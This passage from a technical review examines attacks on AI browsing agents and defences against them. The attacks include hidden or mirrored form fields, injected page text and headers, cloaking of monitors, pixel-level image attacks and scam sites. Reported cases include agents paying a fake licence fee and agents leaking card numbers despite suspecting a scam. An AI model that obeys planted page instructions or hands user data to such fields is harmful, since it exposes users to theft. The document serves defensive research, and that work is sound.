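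A monitor that declares an agent's name can still differ from that agent in other ways, so a site may block the monitor but serve the agent. The researchers used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that had blocked their imitation of it, and it received 77% of them. An outside auditor who is blocked from such pages cannot check what the agent receives.

Sites can also recognise agents by how they behave. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded agents, 30 people and three conventional crawlers on the same set of web pages, and found that different agents could be distinguished by combining their network, browser and behavioural traces. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that browser characteristics alone were unreliable for this, partly because three agents looked identical on a Mac. A site that tracks behaviour could therefore treat a scripted monitor differently from an agent, even if both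 give the same name. Operators can reduce this problem by having real agent products visit their pages and recording what those agents receive.

### What researchers have found on live sites

Injections can stay on the web for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on roughly 9,700 pages in October 2025, then looked up older copies of those pages in the Internet Archive. Of the copies they could retrieve, 93% of those from three months earlier already had an injection, as did 77% from six months earlier and 66% from a year earlier.

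These figures overstate how long a typical injection lasts. The researchers started with injections present in October 2025, and an injection that stays up for a year is far more likely to be there on a given date than one that stays up for a day. Site operators also placed most of these injections themselves and had no reason to remove them. An attack on an honest operator's form could end much sooner, as the Optimizely attack did.

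In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) reports that the security company Signals Corps searched 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 collection, and found headers written for AI systems on 7,959 sites. Nearly all of these headers directed agents to other resources, such as an llms.txt file. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those sent pranks.

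Signals Corps also tested whether agents would obey such headers. Three Claude models came across them during everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was working, and ignored them by default. But when the user's prompt told the models to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs.

For cloaking, the more relevant scan result is that 139 sites sent a header recording whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. These servers already distinguish AI bots from other visitors, as cloaking requires, but the headers don't indicate that they serve agents harmful pages. Andrews recommends auditing important sites under an agent's name.

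### When the operator is the attacker

A malicious operator will not monitor the site for the user's benefit, so the agent developer has to decide which sites to trust. In July 2026, Zscaler reported two campaigns that used malicious sites, which included fake documentation for a Python package that told agents to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler built an agent with payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

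It is unclear whether the scam ever took money from a real agent. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none matched the amount the site requested, according to SC Media. The site also accepted cards, and those payments would not appear in the wallet. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the price may have been set low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

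Zscaler published the addresses of 11 malicious sites, ten of which linked to repositories from a single GitHub account. An agent developer can load such a list into the browser and block the sites on it. Shared threat feeds spread the information further. AlienVault OTX, for example, has an entry on these campaigns.

A blocklist protects users only after someone has found the site, recognised the attack and published the address, and the agent's browser has downloaded the update. Cloaking prolongs the search because the site may serve scanners a harmless page. An attacker can also move to a new address once the old one is listed. Zscaler's report does not give the sites' launch dates, so it cannot show how long users were exposed.

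Reputation scores can cover some of this delay by treating new or little-known sites as riskier before anyone has reported them, but this makes honest new shops look risky too. A good reputation also gives no protection when an attacker contaminates an established site. The BBC and HSBC would have scored well throughout the Optimizely attack, and blocking their whole domains would have cut users off from services they needed. Attackers can also target automated reputation systems. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts that contained text meant to mislead the company's AI-based detection.

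A list of genuine addresses works better against sites that imitate a known business. Zscaler's second campaign impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker. When the researchers gave the models the real DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 accepted the fake one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. An agent developer could keep a list of official addresses for banks, payment services and large shops, but this would not have exposed the fake Python documentation, which imitated no genuine site.

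Developers can also shorten the delay by using their own agents' scans, which also cover cloaked pages. If one agent finds a false field, the developer can warn every other user's agent or block it from the site within minutes, and pass the site's address to other developers. The report needs only the address and a description of the field, not the user's data. Because detectors also flag clean pages, the developer should confirm the field with a different test before blocking a site for everyone.

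## Filtering what the agent reads and training it to ignore page instructions

Blocklists and reputation scores fail when an attacker adds malicious content to a site that people already trust, so an agent also needs protection after it opens a page. The agent's developer decides which representations of the page the model receives and can remove hidden content from them first. A developer who also trains the model can teach it to prioritize the user's request over text on the page.

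### Choosing a page view

A fully transparent note reaches a model that reads the HTML, but not one that works only from screenshots. Plain text can be the riskiest view, because a program that only strips out the tags keeps the hidden words but discards the styling that marks them as hidden.

Khodayari and colleagues tested how the form in which a model receives a page affects whether it follows injections. They picked 100 different injections from their search of the web, each on its own page, and had 13 models summarise every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The forms were plain text, HTML, the raw server response including its headers, and a snapshot, which is a structured outline of the page as the browser displays it. The researchers then read each answer to check whether the model had followed the injection. The last column below is derived from the other two.

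| Page view | Followed the injection | Gave no usable answer | Followed it, leaving out unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Small open models followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text, while other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Khodayari and colleagues think the other three views help because tags, comments and styling indicate that the text is hidden. They also warn that HTML and raw responses look safer than they are, because some pages were too long for some models to process. Excluding those failures changes the results little, and models still followed injections nearly three times as often in plain text as in HTML. This correction is imperfect because small models, which were the easiest to mislead, also had the most trouble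 with long pages.

Commercial models pointed out the injection in 25% of runs and small models in 5%. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

These rates are a poor guide to attacks on forms. Many of the injected instructions were for something unrelated to the page, such as random numbers, and a model summarizing a page has nothing to type into a form. SeeAct's second stage chose an invisible field up to 70% of the time, even though it had the HTML. Keeping the page's structure may let a model notice hidden elements, but having the agent's software check visibility is safer.

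### What SeeAct's screenshot stage prevented

The failed attempts to steal a user's full request from SeeAct show why such a check should work. Liao and colleagues describe the agent's two stages with formulas that simplify to:

d = π₁(i, T, A)

(e, o, v) = π₂(i, h, d, T, A)

Here i is the screenshot, h is the HTML, and d is the first stage's description of the next step. The other letters are as before.

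A fully invisible injection changes h but not i. It can therefore affect which field the agent picks, but not d, which determines what the agent types. The attack stole the full request only when the note was faintly visible and so appeared in i.

The same protection can cover the second stage. Let V(h) be the page's HTML h after the software has removed everything a person could not see. If the agent receives V(h) instead of h, a fully invisible injection does not change its input, so the agent behaves as it would on a clean page, whatever the model or the wording of the injection. An agent should therefore act only on elements that a person could see and click.

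### Applying the rule

The agent's software can enforce the rule at every step of a task:

1. Wait for the page's animations to finish, then capture the screenshot and the DOM together.
2. Remove every element that fails the visibility tests a site operator's scanner would use. Elements further down the page count as visible, because a person could scroll to them.
3. Find out which element is uppermost at the centre of each remaining control. If something unrelated would receive the click, remove the control.
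4. Give the model what is left.
5. Test the chosen element again just before acting on it, since the page may have changed while the model was working.

Removing every invisible text field from what the agent reads can work well, even though the same test is too blunt for a site operator. An operator who deleted all those fields from the site would break the gift-card form, whose message field fades in only after the user ticks a box. The agent loses nothing, because the field appears in its next view of the page after it ticks the box.

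The filter also lets a developer keep the HTML. *Read More, Think More* found that stronger models complete more tasks with HTML than with simpler views, so these models would complete fewer tasks if the developer gave up the HTML to avoid hidden text. Removing only the invisible elements keeps most of the benefit of HTML.

### What the rule costs

The rule slows the agent down when a link is inside a closed menu. A model that reads the full HTML can find the link and go straight to it, but under the rule it has to click the menu's visible button and read the page again. The agents in WebAgentGuard's tests took five to eight seconds to choose an action, so each closed menu would add about that much time. Some menus open only when the pointer rests on them, and for those the agent needs a way to move the pointer without clicking.

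Animations cause a different error. If the software captures the page before a button fades in, the agent may conclude the button does not exist. Capturing the page again when the agent reports a missing control should fix most of these cases, but it may not help on the few pages with continuous animations.

Screen-reader labels are harder to filter, because an aria-label is never visible. Removing all of them would leave some controls without a name, such as a search button that shows only a magnifying glass. A developer can instead filter labels based on whether the control accepts typing. Buttons and links keep their labels. A text field loses its aria-label if the page also displays a label or hint for it, so that the agent relies on the same words a person would. If the field itself is invisible, the filter removes both the field and its label.

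The distinction also helps with transparent checkboxes that lie over drawn ones. The agent can safely use them, because nobody can type a card number into a checkbox. A transparent text field for a security code is more of a problem, because the filter hides the only part of the form that works. The developer can accept that the agent will fail on such forms, or make an exception for transparent fields that don't cover anything else a person could type in.

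Filtering out faint text requires a contrast threshold. A minimum ratio of about 2 would remove the faintly visible note and keep most text that is merely pale. No threshold helps against a plainly visible false field, such as the credit-card field on Wu and colleagues' course page.

### Attacks through the pixels

The rule limits which elements an agent can act on, but not how the model interprets the screenshot. In *EnvInjection*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) changed the colour values of a page's pixels by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. They calculated the changes to make the agent's model produce an action the attacker chose, usually a click at a particular point. The attack, also known as WebInject, succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against five open models. Pop-ups with injected text succeeded at most 35% of the time against the same models.

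The visibility rule does not address the cause of this attack, because the control the agent clicks can be a real one that anyone could see. But the attacker needs both control of the page's code and the model's parameters, which are public only for open models. Wang and colleagues tested the attack on five small models, with no more than about 11 billion parameters, and the agents worked from screenshots alone. They did not test it on closed models.

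Their method also leaves a trace, because it displays the altered picture in place of the page and puts the real controls on top at zero opacity so that the page still works. A strict visibility filter would hide all of those controls and leave the agent unable to act, which would stop the attack but also prevent the agent from completing its task.

A check for transparency would miss a narrower attack. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) criticises WebInject for assuming access to the model and control of the entire page. Its own attack, WebMirage, alters one item among several on a page so that the agent selects that item however the site arranges the others. Such an attack does not need to make the genuine controls transparent.

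### Why a written warning did not work

Liao and colleagues tried giving the agent a similar rule in words. They wrote three versions of a defensive system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Each told the agent to avoid elements that websites do not normally have, to base its decisions strictly on the screenshot, and to choose elements carefully because of possible prompt injection. With GPT-4V, the average attack success rate over the three versions was almost the same as with no warning, both for invisible mirrored fields and for faintly visible forms.

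They suggest two reasons. The injected note reads like harmless guidance, so a warning about malicious content does not seem to apply to it. The model also lacks a clear idea of what belongs on a normal website, so it cannot tell which elements are out of place.

SeeAct's design probably also contributed. Its second stage has to choose from the HTML, where the real field and its copy look nearly identical. Telling the model to trust the screenshot helps little if it cannot identify which of the two fields the screenshot shows. Software can determine this from the browser, so it works better to enforce the rule with a filter than to ask the model to follow it.

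### Training the model to rank its instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank the kinds of text it receives, with the developer's instructions first, then the user's request, and text from web pages last. If two of these conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. Liao and colleagues discuss early versions of this idea from 2024.

To make a typical training example, the developer takes a task and its correct response, adds a conflicting instruction to the page text, and trains the model to give the same response anyway. Other examples contain page instructions that help with the task, such as the format for a date, which the model should still follow. Without these examples, the model might learn to ignore everything on a page that sounds like an instruction.

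Liao and colleagues object that indiscriminately ranking instructions above page content would make web agents less effective. Web pages contain a lot of guidance for users, such as notes on which form fields are required, and an agent that ignored these notes would struggle to complete the form.

A ranking only settles conflicts, and the injected note in their own attack doesn't contradict the user. A user who orders a gift card wants the agent to enter the recipient's name, and the note says where the name should go. The genuine field's label does the same, and it has the same rank because both come from the page. The training therefore gives the model no reason to prefer the genuine field.

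Ranking should help much more against theft of the full request. That note tells the agent to type out its whole task, which conflicts with the user's instructions because the user never asked for this. A developer could also train the model on a narrower principle: a page may determine how the agent enters information, but not which information it gives away. This might stop an agent from entering a card number on a page about choosing courses. It would not protect the recipient's name from a mirrored field, because the task requires the name. If the mirrored field is invisible, the visibility filter protects the name.

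### What developers have measured

Developers rarely publish the effect of this training separately, but they do test finished models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from 1 September, includes a test of browser agents in 110 simulated environments that were not part of the model's training. In each environment, the model always encounters an attack, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page. Professional testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then ran the newer models ten times in each environment, and a program checked whether the injection had worked.

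The models ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, first without safeguards and then with auto mode, which adds a detector for injected instructions and a separate check on the agent's actions.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
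| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Older models account for most of Fable 5.1's failures. When a request seems to involve certain cybersecurity or biology topics, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. This happened in about 16% of attempts, which included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 0.9% of the remaining attempts. A user's protection therefore depends on every model that might answer, not only the one they selected.

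The successes were also concentrated on a few pages. Only 9% of the environments had at least one success in ten attempts, whereas about 24% would have if every attempt had an independent 2.64% chance of success. This helps an attacker, who can leave one effective page online and reach every agent that visits it.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in a test with a graphical interface and no safeguards, an attack on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Success rates based on different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and task.

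The zeros for auto mode are impressive, but ten attempts in one environment are not independent tests. If we count environments rather than attempts, no successes in 110 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The attacks were also fixed in advance. In July, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In the September test, attacks succeeded against the same model in seven environments when it ran without safeguards, so a zero depends heavily on the attacks and safeguards in the test.

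Anthropic's tests outside the browser used a more determined attacker. Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then ran it on the same scenarios. It succeeded in 9% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without injection detectors. A stronger version, with longer and more varied training, succeeded in 57% of attempts without the detectors and 13% with them. All of the stronger version's successes came through an older model that answered in Fable 5.1's place. On 14 tasks with a graphical interface, which are closer to web browsing, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts. Anthropic considers these tests harsher than real conditions because a real attacker would not know the exact scenario or get so many attempts.

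Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that compares models from different developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. It covers coding, software tools and graphical interfaces, but has no separate browser category. In Anthropic's published results, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rate was highest with graphical interfaces, at 4.1%.

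For Google and OpenAI, the nearest equivalents to Anthropic's browser test are the outside tests by Wu and colleagues and by Trajectory Labs, but the results are not comparable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The models keep changing too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card.

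Anthropic's browser test also may not measure how well a model resists false form fields. Anthropic defines prompt injection as an attack that hides an instruction in content the agent will process. A false field with no instruction falls outside that definition, so a model could resist every attack in the test and still type a card number into such a field.

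## Checking the agent's actions and limiting where personal data can go

A model can ignore every instruction on a page and still type the right data into the wrong field. The last chance to prevent this comes after the agent chooses an action and before the data leaves the browser. The agent developer's software carries out the action, so it can block one the model has chosen, but it needs a reliable signal for when to do so. Whether the agent is still making progress on its task and whether it has noted that something looks wrong are both poor signals.

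### A task that goes on as normal

Liao and colleagues measured whether the theft disrupts the agent's work. After each successful attack, they counted the agent's next action as normal if it matched what the agent would have done on a clean page or any of the correct steps still to come. The share of steps with both a theft and a normal next action was very close to the attack success rate, so a monitor that looks for disrupted tasks would have missed almost every theft. The false field disappears after the theft, so it doesn't interfere with the agent's next steps.

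The researchers looked only one step ahead, on saved pages. On a live shop, the genuine name field would still be empty and the form might not go through. The agent would presumably enter the name again, this time in the genuine field because the false one is gone, and the user would see a completed order.

A narrower check is to look for the empty field. After each entry, the agent's software can read the visible field and, if it doesn't hold the value just typed, stop the task before the agent types the email address and card number. The name has already leaked by then, and a script on the page can also alter the genuine field to pass the check, so this can limit the damage but not prevent it.

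### Suspicion that does not stop the agent

An agent's own suspicion is more informative. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, built 91 scam websites and sent agents to them with a user's personal details. Over about 7,500 sessions, they recorded how often critical data, such as a social security number, card number or password, reached the attacker. They also varied the guidance in the agent's prompt:

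| Guidance | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 3 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.0% | 82.3% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| One-line privacy reminder | 36.4% | 47.7% | 83.8% | 81.8% | 62.4% |
| Phishing checklist | 19.1% | 38.9% | 81.4% | 68.5% | 51.9% |
| Pause before submitting and consider whether the site is safe | 24.0% | 36.1% | 77.4% | 60.7% | 49.4% |

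A separate language model read each agent's reasoning to determine whether the agent had identified the site as suspicious. With the last kind of guidance, agents that suspected the site still submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions. According to the paper's abstract, the rate was 66.1% when agents stated no suspicion.

Agents still leaked personal data in 35.9% of the sessions where they voiced suspicion, and this is the failure. The project's web page instead measures failure by the 30-point gap between this rate and the rate for sessions without suspicion, but that gap shows how much better suspicious agents did. Together with the overall leak rate of 49.4%, the two rates imply that agents voiced suspicion in about 55% of sessions, and that those sessions account for about 40% of the leaks. A rule that stopped the agent whenever it voiced suspicion would therefore have prevented at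 most 40% of the leaks, and actually fewer, because some suspicion came too late. For example, one agent running on Llama 4 Scout called the site a probable scam only after submitting a social security number and card details.

These sites were entirely scams, whereas Liao and colleagues' attacks add one invisible false field to an honest page. That gives an agent less to be suspicious about, so relying on it to state its suspicions would probably catch even fewer of their attacks.

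*ScamWorld* (2026), a test of agents against online fraud, found a similar gap. Agents identified 97% of scam websites when asked directly, but stopped and reported the site in only 75% of runs where they had a task to do. When asked, they also identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them. The two tests used different instructions, so the agents may not have recognised the scam during the task.

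Adding a sentence to the user's request that warned the agent to check for scams before paying or sharing details cut deception by 24 percentage points in the three models tested. Warnings had almost no effect against Liao and colleagues' injections, probably because a contaminated page on a genuine site may lack the visible signs that an agent can check for on a scam site.

Models also follow ordinary prompt injections on pages they can identify as contaminated. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues had fifteen models classify pages as clean or contaminated and, separately, carry out a user's task on the contaminated ones. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 1.97%.

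The 74.15% figure somewhat overstates how much the models recognised, because several of them flag many pages. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, flagged 69% of the clean pages in the same page view. Even so, a model's ability to spot an injection is weak evidence that it will resist one.

Roy and colleagues conclude that a defence should intercept the submission, using a check that the agent's reasoning does not control. WebAgentGuard's parallel guard is separate from the agent but relies on another model's judgement. Ordinary code can apply a fixed rule instead. If a false field sends its contents a second after typing stops, there is no submission to intercept, so the rule has to apply before the agent types.

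### Keeping personal data outside the model

If the model never has the user's card number, no page can persuade it to type one. The agent's software can hold the data and give the model placeholders:

1. Before the model reads the user's request, the software replaces each personal item with a placeholder, such as {recipient_name}, and stores the real value.
2. Before the agent opens any page, the software records the site and the kind of field to which each item may go.
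3. The model plans with the placeholders. To enter the name, it picks a field and asks the software to type {recipient_name} there.
4. The software compares that field with its record.
5. If they match, it inserts the real name. Otherwise it leaves the field empty.

For a data item d and a field e, the rule in step 4 is:

insert d into e only if site(e) = site(d), purpose(e) = purpose(d), and e is visible

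The software should set the list of sites before the agent reads any page, because a page the agent has read may have influenced its choice of sites. This is easy if the user names the shop. If the user asks for the cheapest gift card anywhere, the agent has to read several sites before choosing one, and the rule becomes looser.

All three conditions are necessary. The site condition alone does not stop Liao and colleagues' attack, because the false field is on the genuine shop's page. The purpose condition prevents the agent from typing the card number into a field for a name. The software can work out a field's purpose from the same autocomplete values, names and labels that a scanner uses. But a mirrored field copies the genuine field's naming, so its purpose appears the same. Only the visibility condition blocks a hidden mirrored field, and a visible one passes all three conditions.

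The approach works best on the course-selection page with a card-number field, where most of the earlier defences failed. The task involves no payment, so its record contains no approved destination for a card number. The field therefore stays empty even if the agent has a card on file, and the software doesn't have to detect that the field is out of place.

A further rule, aimed at theft of the user's full request, allows only one data item per field. An email field may receive only {email}, so the software blocks the model from typing the whole request there. Liao and colleagues counted this kind of theft as successful only if the agent typed nearly the entire request into one field. The rule would therefore have reduced their 16% success rate to zero, provided the software recognised the items in the request.

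An attacker could still collect the items one at a time through several fields. Some fields, such as a search box or a gift message, also need free text. For these, the software can only compare the text with the stored items and refuse it if it contains more than one.

Placeholders have drawbacks too. The software may fail to recognise an unusual name as personal data, and then the model sees it and can type it anywhere. Sites also redisplay data the user has entered, for example on an order summary, so the software has to mask the stored values in every later page view. Some tasks also depend on the hidden value. An agent can't choose the right delivery option for an address without the country, so the software would have to reveal that part.

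### Inspecting what leaves the browser

Once a page contains personal data, the agent's browser can also check each request the page tries to send. A site's Content Security Policy, written by the site operator, restricts destinations in a similar way, but the agent developer sets the browser's rule and nobody at the website can loosen it. The browser has to hold each request until the check is complete, because logging it afterwards wouldn't prevent the theft.

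One version of the check searches each request for the exact stored values. This causes few false alarms, but it misses data that a script encodes or splits across several requests. The other version ignores the contents and allows requests only to approved hosts.

*Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data through web requests, suggests supplementing a list of approved hosts with other safeguards. The browser should follow redirects to their final destination, because an approved host may redirect a request to an unapproved one. It should also compare requests to find data sent in pieces, and limit how many requests a session can send. The paper offers these as directions for effective defence, not as a complete solution.

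Approving too few hosts breaks legitimate forms, because many shops send a partly typed address to a lookup service or payment details to a separate company. Approving too many gives an attacker a permitted host to use, as with a loose Content Security Policy. A developer could start with the shop's own host and a list of well-known payment companies, and apply the restriction only from the moment the agent types personal data.

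### The gift-card example under each check

Suppose a user orders a gift card from shop.example. In one case, a compromised library has added an invisible copy of the recipient's name field and sends its contents to collector.example. In the other, the shop's dishonest owner sells customers' names.

| Check | Contaminated library | Malicious operator |
|---|---|---|
| Approved site only | Allows the name, because the false field is on the shop's page | Allows the name |
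| Approved site and purpose | Allows the name in a mirrored field | Allows the name |
| Approved site and purpose, visible fields only | Refuses | Allows the name in the genuine field |
| One item per field | Allows the name but refuses the full request | Allows the name but refuses the full request |
| Approved hosts for outgoing requests | Blocks the request to collector.example | Allows the request to shop.example |

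The visibility condition and the host list each stop the contaminated library, but a developer gains by using both because they fail for different reasons. The host list would still block the request if the false field were visible, and the visibility condition would still keep the name out of the field if the script sent the data through a permitted host.

Neither defense helps when the site's operator is dishonest. The user wants the shop to have the recipient's name, and no check in the browser can control what the shop's server does with it afterwards. A dishonest operator does not need an injection either. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* describes attacker-owned sites that obtained sensitive data from agents through simple page design, without hidden text or planted instructions. It reports tests of twelve recent models with three kinds of agent software.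 Roy and colleagues' results on scam sites are consistent with this. Whether those sites displayed their planted instructions, hid them or disguised them as system messages made no statistically significant difference to how much the agents leaked.

The software can still limit the data it gives such a site. A shop that emails gift cards doesn't need a date of birth or a social security number, so the record should contain no approved field for either. When the order does need sensitive data, a substitute such as a card number that works for one purchase up to a set amount can limit the loss. To prevent the remaining loss, the agent has to avoid the site altogether, which depends on the blocklists and lists of genuine addresses covered earlier.

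### Information-flow control

Placeholders protect items that the software knows about in advance. Information-flow control extends this protection to everything the agent reads by labeling each piece of data and using the labels to decide what the agent may do with it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES for agents that use tools such as email and calendars. Each piece of data has two labels. One records whether it comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it:

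readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If the shop and the payment company may read a card number, and the shop and the courier may read an address, then only the shop may read a message that contains both.

Anything the model writes inherits the labels of everything it has read, because nobody can reliably tell which part of the input influenced the output. Before the agent uses a tool, FIDES can check that any action with serious consequences, such as a payment, depends only on trusted data, and that data goes only to recipients on the data's list of readers.

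Applied strictly, these rules would stop an agent from making payments or sending most messages after it had read a single email from an outsider. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to a tool, much as it would a placeholder. If it needs information from the contents, it can query a second model that has no tools.

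FIDES can also restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. Suppose the user wants the agent to create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. The main model learns only whether there is a request, and the second model extracts the date and time into another variable. A malicious email could cause the second model to answer incorrectly, but it could not give the main model new instructions.

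Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker's goals in four simulated settings. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no protection. With the rules in force, none did. The agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, however:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
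| Rules, but no hidden variables | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with both | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Part of this loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty using variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and a system that forbids untrusted text from causing payments has to refuse.

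The rules cover data that the agent passes to a tool, but not what an observer can infer from its choice of action. *AgentTell* (2026) tested for such leaks in browser agents. In each task, the agent learned a secret on one website and then used another, where some actions would reveal the secret and a more general one would not. For instance, an agent might keep a user's illness out of every text field but reveal it by selecting a support group for that illness. *AgentTell* cites a finding that web agents overshare about five times more through their actions than through typed text. A check on typed text misses leaks through actions, whether it uses labels or placeholders.

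### Versions for browser agents

Tools such as "send email" have known effects, so FIDES can match each one to a rule. In a browser, a click might open a menu or delete an account. A web page also mixes the operator's own text with reviews and advertisements, and only the operator knows for certain which is which. Researchers published several approaches to these problems in 2026.

The simplest defense labels each piece of data with the site it came from. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called SOPGuard. Browsers already prevent a script on one site from reading data on another, but an agent can read data on one site and type it into another. SOPGuard tracks the data as the agent processes it, and the browser prompts the user for approval before the agent enters data from one site into another. In the team's own tests, SOPGuard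 eliminated forbidden transfers and added 2% to 6% to the running time.

SOPGuard would not detect the theft of the recipient's name, because the name comes from the user's request, not from another website, and the false field is on the site the user chose.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, adapted the approach of FIDES to browsers. The user, or a public reputation database, supplies a list of trusted sites. The operators of those sites label the elements on their pages, marking a review as untrusted, for example, or a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES then does the following at each step:

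1. It replaces untrusted or private content with variables before the model sees the page.
2. If the model asks to see a variable, SPIDES reveals it and applies its labels to everything the model does from then on.
3. It allows clicks, page changes and form submissions on a trusted site only if no untrusted data could have influenced them.
4. It allows the agent to fill in a field without submitting it if no untrusted data influenced the action, or if the site is an authorised reader of the data.
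5. It asks the user about anything else.

Zverev and colleagues compared SPIDES with SOPGuard and with UCM, an earlier system that hides untrusted content but does not protect private data. They built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The ranges below cover all five models, and some of the figures are derived from the published results for each type of task and attack.

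| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% to 96% | 58% to 91% |
| SOPGuard | 53% to 73% | 58% to 93% |
| UCM | 5% to 7% | 43% to 68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67% to 86% |

The attack success rates are far higher than an attacker would achieve in practice. In the 50 of 56 attacks that plant an instruction, the researchers assumed that the model obeys whenever the instruction reaches it. That is reasonable for testing a defence that is supposed to work whatever the model does, but the rates don't measure how easily GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.5 is misled.

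With two of the five models, the agent completed more tasks with SPIDES than with no defence. This was partly because model providers' safety filters sometimes block requests containing passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that content from the main model. SPIDES roughly doubled the cost per task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

The completion rates for SPIDES also depend on a person. It requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the researchers assumed an ideal user who approved every harmless request and refused every dangerous one. UCM+, their extension of UCM, may be more relevant to an agent that works alone because it never requests approval. It lets the second model return free text in a hidden variable, and it also stopped every attack. With Claude Sonnet 5, UCM+ completed 72% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82% for SPIDES.

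### Why a perfect score does not cover a contaminated library

The 56 attacks in the SPIDES tests came from attacker-run websites, posts by other users and frames such as advertisements, and none came through the trusted site's own code. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that a supply-chain attack, which contaminates the page itself, undermines SPIDES. They leave that threat to other defences, such as Content Security Policy and Subresource Integrity.

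On a trusted site, SPIDES treats any unlabeled element as trusted and public so that operators don't have to label everything. In the gift-card example, a contaminated library adds a false field to the shop's form, and SPIDES treats both the field and the note in its aria-label as trusted. The model reads the note and tries to type the recipient's name into the field. SPIDES detects no untrusted data influencing the action, so it allows the typing, and the library's script then sends the name away.

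SPIDES also treats the user's request as public, so it would not protect a name in the request. A user can instead supply personal data in a separate document with a list of authorised sites, and SPIDES then hides the data behind variables. This is the closest tested design to the placeholder rule above, but it ties each item to a site rather than a field. Adding the purpose and visibility conditions would keep the data out of invisible fields on authorised sites. This would also require no work from site operators, unlike the labels that the rest of SPIDES depends on.

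Another system, ceLLMate, filters outgoing requests. As Zverev and colleagues describe it, the operator publishes a map of what each type of request does, such as placing an order or changing a password, and the browser blocks requests that the user's task does not need. ceLLMate also relies on an honest operator, and it does not track whether untrusted text influenced the requests it allows.

### What Chrome enforces

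Chrome's auto browse feature lets Google's Gemini carry out tasks on websites. Google describes two protections beyond the model's own training. The first is a "user alignment critic", a separate model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. According to 9to5Google, the critic sees only a description of the action, not the page's unfiltered content, so an injected instruction cannot reach it directly. After a veto, the agent makes a new plan. If it keeps failing, Chrome returns control to the user.

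The second protection limits which sites the agent can use during a task. Each task has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*.

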